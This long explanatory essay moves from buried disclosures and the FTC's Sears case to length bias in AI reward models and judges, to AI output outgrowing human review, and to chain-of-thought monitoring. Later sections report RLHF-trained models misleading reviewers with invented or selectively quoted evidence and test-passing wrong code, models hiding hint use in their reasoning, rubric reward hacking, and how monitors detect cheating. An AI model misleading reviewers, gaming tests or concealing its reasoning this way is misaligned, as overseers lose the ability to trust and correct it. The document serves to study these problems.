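One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the sender would mind if the reader found the fact at once. The long-winded writer wouldn't mind, and might even be relieved. The lawyer with her 200 warnings wouldn't mind either, because a customer who reads a warning has less reason to sue. A landlord who hid the termination clause among the bicycle rules would be dismayed if a tenant turned straight to page 31.

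The test works well for these examples, but it can wrongly classify honest people as deceptive. A company that has lost money would probably prefer investors not to notice, even if it announces the loss in the first line of its report. To count as deception, the wish for a fact to go unnoticed must also have influenced how the sender wrote or arranged the document.

It also helps to ask whether the sender would have put the fact in the same place if it had been good news. A company that always reports its results on page 3 passes this test, but one that moves them to page 90 after a bad year needs to explain why. This test can be too harsh as well. The managers in the experiment by Asay and colleagues would fail it, mostly because they took extra trouble to explain good news clearly.

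The test can also be too lenient, because some senders don't care whether anyone finds the fact. A website owner who copies 8,000 words of terms from a competitor without reading them wouldn't mind if a customer spotted a harsh clause. He isn't deceiving his customers, but they are no better informed than if he were.

### Three objections

Defenders of long disclosures can argue, first, that the reader is responsible for what she doesn't read. An adult who signs a contract without reading it knows she hasn't read it, and she accepts a risk to save time. Many companies also make customers tick a box that says they have read the terms. A customer who ticks it without reading them makes the only false statement in the transaction.

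This is a good argument for holding people to their contracts, but it doesn't refute the charge of deception. None of the definitions requires the victim to have been careful, and people who fall for obvious frauds are still victims of fraud. A company that knows almost nobody reads its terms also has a weak claim to have relied on the ticked box. The objection is stronger if the reader would have missed the fact wherever it was, because burying it then had no effect. But when reading everything would take hundreds of hours a year, it is sensible to skip most of it, which weakens the objection.

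Someone who concedes that burying a fact is deception can still argue that it is much less serious than lying. The University of Arkansas' *Why Lying is Worse Than Trickery* quotes Chisholm and Feehan's argument that a lie is a "breach of faith" because the listener has a right to expect that the speaker believes what they say, whereas other kinds of deception violate no such right. That may be true of a bluff in poker, but it is less convincing for a disclosure required by law or contract, because the reader has a right to the information and a sender who hides it among other material undermines that right.

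The second objection is that burying a fact leaves people ignorant, which is different from deceiving them. If I hide part of a newspaper so that you don't read about an earthquake, you end up with no belief about the earthquake, rather than a false belief that it didn't happen. The tenant who never reached page 31 may likewise have had no belief about whether it contained anything important. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson also treats preventing people from acquiring true beliefs as separate from deception.

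This objection succeeds in many cases, and asking readers can show which ones. Before the tenant learns of the clause, someone could ask her whether the landlord can end the lease early. If she answers, "I don't know", he has kept her ignorant. If she answers, "No, it's a normal lease", she has a false belief, but someone must still establish whether the document's layout caused or sustained it. The customer surveys that Ayres and Schwartz propose would collect this kind of evidence.

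Ignorance can do as much damage as a false belief, since the tenant could lose her home at two weeks' notice either way. So even if the objection succeeds, it affects what we call the wrong more than how serious it is. Philosophers have often described "keeping someone in the dark" as withholding or concealing information. *Shedding light on keeping people in the dark (2020)* argues that these are only some of the means of keeping someone in the dark, not a definition of it. On that view, a landlord could keep a tenant in the dark even while handing her the page she needs. Cohen argues that manipulation can also cause false beliefs without being deceptive, and that the usual definitions of deception need to be narrowed to exclude such cases.

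The third objection is that intent is hard to prove. A schemer and a careless writer can produce the same document, so the best evidence of intent is usually in private messages and drafts. Careful schemers avoid leaving any, so those found to have deceived may mostly be people who were clumsy or indiscreet. If the aim is to protect readers, this is a strong reason not to make liability depend on intent, though a lack of proof doesn't mean that no deception took place.

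### The net impression and the Sears case

American consumer law avoids the problem by not requiring proof of intent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the practice misled anyone. Much of what the agency calls deceptive is therefore what Carson would call misleading.

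The FTC judges an advertisement or a sale by its *net impression*, the overall message a reasonable consumer takes from it. It considers "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", in the words of a court quoted in its policy statement. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may only glance at the headline. In one case the agency accepted fine print for "a qualification of only limited relevance", which fits the Gricean idea that readers expect fine print to contain only minor points. In another, it excused a possibly misleading contest headline because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it.

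The policy statement also distinguishes ignorance from false belief. The FTC dismissed a complaint that sellers of unmarked craft goods in Alaska had misled buyers into thinking Alaska Natives had made the goods by hand, because nobody had shown that buyers assumed this. But it held that a dealer who sells a late-model used car at close to list price can mislead buyers by not disclosing hard previous use, since some will assume there was none.

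The agency applied this approach to a buried fact in 2009, when it brought a case against Sears Holdings Management Corporation, which handled marketing for the Sears and Kmart stores. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Sears Holdings Management Corporation* (2009), 15 of every 100 visitors to the two stores' websites from April 2007 to January 2008 got a pop-up invitation to join "My SHC Community". The pop-up didn't mention any software. People who gave their email address then received a longer invitation, which offered $10 to those who joined and kept some "research software" on their computers for at least a month. This invitation said the software would "confidentially track your online browsing".

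The next page didn't mention the software either. The registration page that followed had a license agreement in a box that showed ten lines at a time. The description of what the software did began at about line 75, so a customer had to scroll through more than seven boxes of text to reach it. The description started with processor speed, memory and the type of printer, and then disclosed that the software monitored all Internet activity on the computer, including secure sessions that might contain financial or health information. To continue, customers had to tick a box stating that they had read and agreed to the terms.

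The software largely did what the agreement described. It sent Sears's servers the text of bank statements, drug prescription records and library borrowing histories, and the senders, recipients and subjects of some emails. The law firm commenting on Mondaq found it striking that the FTC had acted against a company that had "fully disclosed" its practices. A court that looked only at whether customers had agreed might well have enforced the terms, since judges usually uphold agreements that people accept by ticking a box.

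The FTC nevertheless charged Sears with deception. It argued that the phrase "online browsing" described only part of the tracking and that a long license agreement was not an adequate place to disclose the rest. The complaint did not allege that Sears meant to hide anything. An expert could find the description, and by January 2008 Ben Edelman of Harvard Business School had criticized Sears on his blog for failing to inform members adequately (Corbin, 2008, *The Sneaky Side of Sears*). Experts' ability to find the description didn't help Sears, because the invitation was addressed to ordinary shoppers.

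Sears settled without any finding of wrongdoing, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning. The case also doesn't establish that burying a fact is deceptive by itself. The FTC's charge depended on the email's incomplete description, which gave customers a specific false belief that the license agreement didn't correct. Claims under the buried facts doctrine in securities law have succeeded in similar circumstances, where shareholders read something reassuring at the front of a document and the bad news was at the back. If Sears had sent customers only the license agreement, many of them would have had no belief about what the software did, and the charge of deception would have been harder to make. The FTC could still have called the practice unfair, which is a separate violation.

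The settlement changed where Sears had to disclose its tracking but did not require it to shorten the license agreement. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2009), before installing any tracking software in future, Sears had to tell customers clearly what the software would record, on a separate screen from the license agreement, and get their express consent. It also had to destroy the data it had already collected.

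Sears later asked the FTC to narrow the order. The Consumer Federation of America (2017) wanted clearer wording, so that nobody could read the proposed exception as covering everything a consumer does with an app. The FTC granted the petition and excluded software that tracks consumers only in ways they expect. This follows from the net-impression test, since a customer who already expects a practice has no false belief for the seller to correct. It also means that as people get used to more tracking, sellers need to disclose less of it prominently.

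## Length bias in human and model judgments of AI answers

People wrote most of the long documents described so far and decided how much to put in them. The length of an AI language model's answer depends largely on how its developers trained it, and much of that training rewards answers that judges like. The judges may be people or other language models, and both can show *length bias*, a tendency to favor longer answers more than their content merits.

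### How a small preference grows

Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask judges which is better. They use the choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. The usual method assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%. The developers then have the language model write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

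Length bias adds a term to this formula. Suppose judges give a bonus of 0.2 for every 100 words. If A leads by *q* in quality and has *d* hundred more words than B,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*q* + 0.2*d*)</sup>)

For two equally good answers, *q* is 0:

| Extra words in A | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 200 | 60% |
| 500 | 73% |

If an answer that is 200 words longer wins 60% of the time against an equally good rival, then a shorter answer good enough to win 60% of the time at equal length wins only half the time against the longer one.

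Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit, because the reward model gives the longer of two equally good answers a higher score every time. Developers usually limit the change with a penalty, of strength *b*, for straying from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best trade-off between score and penalty. For two answers, it implies

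new odds of the longer answer = old odds × e<sup>(score gap / *b*)</sup>

Suppose a model is initially equally likely to write 200 or 400 words of the same quality, and the longer answer scores 0.4 higher. If *b* is 0.1, the odds of the longer answer become 55 to 1, so the model writes it 98% of the time, although judges preferred it only 60% of the time. A penalty five times as strong would limit this to 69%.

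### History: findings from 2023 and 2024

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this growth in small language models trained on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack is based on votes for technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

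| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which judges preferred the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

For the last row, the researchers grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much scores rose within each band. On WebGPT, nearly all the improvement came from answers shifting into longer-length bands. Stack's answers were already close to the maximum length, which may be why length explained less of the improvement there.

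The reward models relied on length much more than the original judges did. Singhal and colleagues found that the models learned little from most pairs, and that their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favor the longer answer.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only being close to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% after ordinary training. On RLCD, the length formula did slightly better than ordinary training, 64% to 63%. The judges may also have been biased toward length, but that can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer on average than the ones produced by training for length. The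 researchers suspect that the penalty for straying from the original model kept the trained model from repeating itself and pushed it to write more descriptively.

Balancing the training pairs, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, had mixed results. It led to shorter answers that the judges preferred on Stack, but left the reward model barely more accurate than chance on WebGPT.

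### Correcting a benchmark for length

Scores on benchmarks that relied on model judges were also easy to inflate. AlpacaEval has a version of GPT-4 compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, but 22.9% of the time when told to be concise. They also cite 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues and by Wu and Aji, among others, on judges' reliance on features such as length.

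To correct for this, they fitted a formula much like the one above to the judge's choices:

chance of winning = logistic(*M* + *c* × tanh(*d*/*s*) + *I*)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, as in the earlier formula. *M* is the model's advantage over the baseline, and *I* accounts for the difficulty of each instruction. *d* is the difference in length, and *s* is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so the 500th extra word matters less than the 50th, and *c* measures how strongly length affects the result. With *d* set to zero, the formula predicts how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

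This narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%, but it narrowed some other models' ranges less. Claude 2.1 ranged from 9.2% to 24.4% before the correction and from 18.2% to 30.3% after it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) likewise moved another model's corrected score between 23% and 29% by changing the requested length. Some variation is reasonable, since a very concise answer may leave out something useful.

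The correction assumes that equal length is the right basis for comparison and that the length term doesn't capture real quality. Suppose a model writes longer answers when a legal question has an important exception, and the judge prefers them because they explain the exception. The correction may attribute that preference to length and remove it. The correction can also be exploited. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard they added reduced the corrected rate only to 12.2%.

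The corrected ranking matched Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, more closely than the original did, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models in the comparison, the improvement was not quite statistically significant, but it suggests that the model judge had given length more weight than people did.

### Reward models since then

Newer reward models can have the opposite fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school math problems, where an answer can be longer without being more correct. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a padded correct one of about 477. Padding the correct answer would not change how often a reward model without length bias chose it over the wrong one.

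All five models showed a length bias. An older one picked short correct answers no more often than chance but usually picked padded correct ones. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove a bias toward long answers, penalized padding so much that they sometimes picked a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

Some developers have brought back the incentive to write more by scoring answers against a *rubric*, a checklist written for each question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that 90.2% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims. A judge using the rubric preferred these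 answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that the answers became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. They did not show that the rubric's emphasis on content caused the decline, but that emphasis creates an incentive similar to the one Wagner and Walker found in disclosure law, which usually punishes omission but not excess.

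### Model judges

Recent studies of model judges seem to disagree about length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges released up to April 2026 on 2,391 pairs of answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was at most about 0.01. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by contrast, doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a judge's ranking, and the rise was between 1.66 and 3.00 places for multi-turn conversations.

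The two studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues calculated a simple correlation across all pairs without controlling for quality. If the longer answers in MT-Bench were somewhat better, a fair judge would have chosen them more often, so a correlation near zero could hide a mild bias against length. The medical study compared answers to the same question from the same judge and controlled for which model wrote them. But it also did not separate useful detail from padding, so its figures are not a pure measure of bias. Norman and colleagues recommend giving length bias less prominence when testing judges on standard comparisons, but that seems premature given the medical results.

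Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated padding from content more directly. He had judges compare 50 answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long that deserved no better than a tie. Another 25 pairs set a complete answer against a version that had been cut off. For the expanded pairs, he subtracted the share of choices for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one:

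| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer | 
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges chose the complete answer over the cut-off one at least 88% of the time, so even those that tended to reject padding usually favored longer answers when the extra length was useful. The test is small, and Claude's apparent preference for brevity is based on a difference of six pairs. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

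Formatting had a larger effect than length. Given the same content with and without formatting such as headings and bold type, four of the five judges strongly favored the formatted version. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose it only 57% of the time on average. A long answer divided into lists may therefore benefit from biases toward both length and formatting.

Length bias is sometimes small. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which covers questions about software code, model judges scored short, medium and long answers lower on average than people did. The gap tended to be slightly smaller for longer answers, but length explained only about 3% of its variation. Judges that handle images as well as text did worse in *MM-JudgeBias* (2026). A wordier version of the same answer swayed them more easily than the order of the two answers did.

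### Human raters and the case for longer answers

People may prefer longer answers because those answers are better. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using data from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, after controlling for the model and for features such as relevance and formatting. When people compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, the same increase in length was associated with a rating 1.84 points higher.

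Many of these people had reason to want longer answers. The median answer had only 57 words, and at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, compared with 7% who asked for shorter ones. A preference for 100 words over 50 doesn't show that people would also prefer 2,000 over 1,000. The preference for length was much weaker in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones averaged 940.

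Chen and colleagues also found that people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. That is a sensible guess when readers can't check the facts, but it can be wrong. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the medical answers that won comparisons were longer than the losing answers but no safer.

In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after the researchers controlled for length. The extra length may not have caused the confusion, because a confused student may prompt a longer reply.

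Researchers can test the effects of content and length separately by rewriting answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) used models instructed to fill some answers with trivia and tangents, and to explore the core of the question in others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) turned vague overviews into specific answers of roughly the same length. Such rewrites are better evidence than a correlation, although a model that rewrites an answer may also change its accuracy or tone.

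Longer answers are therefore often better, especially when the alternative is very short or incomplete. But this does not explain why several judges preferred padded answers that said nothing new, or why training on a rubric made answers longer and less accurate.

### Corrections on leaderboards and in training

Leaderboards based on human votes now use corrections similar to AlpacaEval's. Arena's "style control" for Chatbot Arena adds terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the formula that turns votes into scores. When LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, introduced it, Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third place on difficult prompts. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which gives rankings from September 2025, describes controls for length, formatting and loading time.

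These corrections can stop a developer from raising a model's rank just by adding words to its answers. But they adjust only the scores, so the answers stay as long as before. They also rely on AlpacaEval's assumption that the length term captures only style, not substance.

Developers who want shorter answers have to change the training, which can create new problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained it without the penalty. One plausible reason is that a model can save words by dropping its caveats, and reward models tend to treat answers without caveats as confident.

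A correction for length bias can also look successful when it isn't. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method on five reward models. Across all questions, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four newest models tended to score shorter ones higher after the correction. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

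Shorter answers aren't necessarily better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model whose answers became less appropriate after it was trained with a rubric. A variant that wrote 42% less was no better. The researchers call length "the vehicle, not the cause", because the decline came from rewarding the model for meeting items on a checklist.

### Long answers without a motive

Length bias can produce verbose answers without any intent to hide information. A judge who prefers the fuller of two answers may be trying to reward helpfulness. But the added length can unintentionally obscure information, and readers may miss much of it. Someone with just enough time to read a 2,000-word report would get through only 43% of a version lengthened by the same factor as the WebGPT answers.

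Length is also a poor warning sign of bad results when training has made a model wordy, because the model writes at length about good and bad results alike. In the secret-number experiment, a long report usually meant a low number because senders with low numbers chose to write at length.

This innocent explanation doesn't rule out concealment in a particular case. A developer could compare the model's reports on many tasks that succeeded with its reports on many similar tasks that failed. If the reports on failures were consistently longer, or stated the outcome later, a general bias toward length would not explain the difference. The developer would still have to check whether failures take more explaining.

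## AI reports and reasoning that reviewers cannot read in full

Making that comparison would mean reading many reports, and AI systems already write much more than people have time to check. Some of this text, such as an agent's account of a finished task, is written for reviewers. The rest is work that somebody may need to inspect, such as code or the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

### The volume of AI output

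Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a *pull request*, a set of edits that a colleague can review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In that time, the share the company labeled AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The company came close to its target after ten months, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The added pull requests were also larger, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

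In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A referee who spent one working week on each manuscript would need about 15 years to review them all.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Someone who read only those two and trusted the construction could have checked everything else in them and still missed the problem. The quick withdrawal is encouraging but weak evidence about the other 719 manuscripts,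 which people may have read less closely or not at all. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

AI developers also publish long reports on the safety of their own models. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of its report on the previous model. Reading it at a page a minute would take two hours. Dilution is a greater danger in such a report than in a proof, because one wrong step ruins a proof no matter how many good steps surround it.

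### When a machine check replaces reading

About 45% of the OpenAI manuscripts came with some code in *Lean*, a language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Lean's checking program, the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" that exists because no mathematician can personally verify every result.

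A formal check greatly reduces how much a person has to read. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> if *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number above 2. Anthropic has produced a Lean proof of it that is 13 million lines long. At one line a second, a person working full-time would need about 450 days to read it. Lean's kernel can check those lines instead, so the person only has to read the statement of the theorem, which is about two lines long.

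Those two lines need care, though. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version that looks right but is false, because it allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof. If the code covered only exponents divisible by four, for instance, the kernel would accept a short proof based on one of Fermat's own arguments, and anyone who didn't read the statement would think the kernel had confirmed the whole theorem.

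Some statements are long because they rest on long definitions. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, an important kind of algebraic structure. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully. It argues that by far the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

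The code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees proof code attached to a paper may assume that it does. The code can therefore mislead her even though every line is correct. This looks like inadvertent opacity, and the blogger suspects that OpenAI published while some of the code was unfinished.

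Somebody also has to run the check, which can take more computing power than a reviewer has. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For many of the OpenAI papers, nobody had systematically run these tests by mid-November, although the author had no reason to expect the papers to fail.

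The kernel is also software and can have bugs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very good at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it is logically consistent, assuming the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Another is a version in a different programming language, so a fault in one language's tools is unlikely to affect both. Con-leche checks all of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. Its creator recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that mathematicians used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

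A formal check can replace most of the reading when the claim is precise enough to state in code, a person checks the statement and its definitions, and someone runs a trustworthy checker. Most claims in agents' reports aren't that precise. For example, the meaning of "I tested the new login page and found no serious problems" depends on what the agent tested and what it considers serious, and a formal checker can't determine either.

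### Reviewers with a few minutes

An early experiment showed that training can make AI errors harder for hurried people to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the reviewers made many more mistakes afterwards:

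| Task | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, before and after training | Share of all judgments that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Each question had two possible answers, so the reviewers in the first row did worse than chance.

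The reviewers had too little time to read the whole passage, so they had to rely on the model's own argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would finish only a fifth of that in three minutes. After training, the model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Selective quotation also fooled some people who checked the passage, because the quoted words did appear in it.

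The programs became harder to read. The wrong ones had more tangled logic and fewer of the small, separate functions that let a reader check one part at a time. The students couldn't follow the code, so they ran a few tests of their own instead, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed them. The students spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds, against 540 before training), so less effort doesn't explain the result.

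The programming result was partly built into the experiment. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. A model that learns to pass simple tests will fool people who rely on them. The question-answering result doesn't have this problem, because one of its reward models was trained on ordinary votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers also found that wrong answers from models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. They didn't vary the time limit, so the study doesn't show how many more minutes the reviewers needed. The models are also long out of date.

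Newer studies observe programmers at work instead of timing them. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, analyzed 33,596 AI-written pull requests in public projects and found that 61% had no recorded review at all. That figure sounds alarming, but the picture changes when the comparison covers only projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests in the data:

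| Who reviewed it | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In the shared projects, people reviewed 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of their comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written code. The remaining comments include short ones like "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so the study can't show how closely anyone read the code.

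Reviews of AI-written code can also take longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 public projects. Human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. More than 95% of the comments from AI reviewers were about defects or improvements, while human reviewers also asked questions to understand the code and shared what they knew about the project.

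At the company that set out to double its output, AI reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet the share of changes the company later reversed and the number of later fixes both stayed flat. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found no link between agents' contributions and a higher risk of defects.

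These are good reasons not to assume that unread code is bad code. AI reviewers may be catching what people used to catch, or the agents may write decent code. But both measures count only problems that someone later noticed and corrected. If people read less, some defects will take longer to surface, and a study that ends in April 2026 would miss those that surface in 2027. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), an overview of this research, similarly argues that knowing whether a project accepts a change is not enough to judge how the review went.

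### Longer reasoning and the monitors that read it

Many models write reasoning text, called a *chain of thought*, before or between their answers and actions. A reviewer can search it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this kind of monitoring a promising but imperfect way to oversee AI systems and warned that it might be fragile. Length can help the reviewer here, because a model that writes down more of its reasoning leaves more evidence.

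OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with 13 evaluations in 24 settings. In some, researchers slipped a hint into a problem and asked whether a monitor, itself an AI model, could tell from the reasoning that the hint had changed the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify which method the model had used, or predict whether it had cheated. One of the scores multiplies two rates:

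share of true cases that the monitor flags × share of other cases that it clears

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. In almost every setting, monitors did much better with access to the model's reasoning than with only its actions and answers. They also did better when the model reasoned for longer.

OpenAI found that developers could deliberately choose a smaller model that reasons at length, which can roughly match a larger model that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor. This choice requires more computing and slightly reduces ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also gave monitors more information. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning that the question prompted rather than from the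 model's direct reply. However, OpenAI trained each model in the size comparison only once, and the monitors did badly on one test of flattery.

The benefit of length depends on the reader finishing the text. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 words of reasoning during a long task. A person with eight minutes can read 4% of them, but a monitoring model can read them all. Longer reasoning can therefore make an agent easier for a machine to oversee but harder for a person to oversee directly.

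A reviewer who reads a model's whole chain of thought can still miss the real cause of an answer, because the chain of thought may leave it out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint attached. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint to change its answer, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025. The reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not a sign of candor. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that the same model tends to reveal more when it thinks longer, because Chen and colleagues compared separate answers.

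Since then, models have become better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured what models can do with no written reasoning and how far they can control what their reasoning says. The first ability improved as models got better at predicting text after their initial training (lower *perplexity*), and with some changes to their internal design. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for how well a model can be monitored through its reasoning, but conclude that this monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent.

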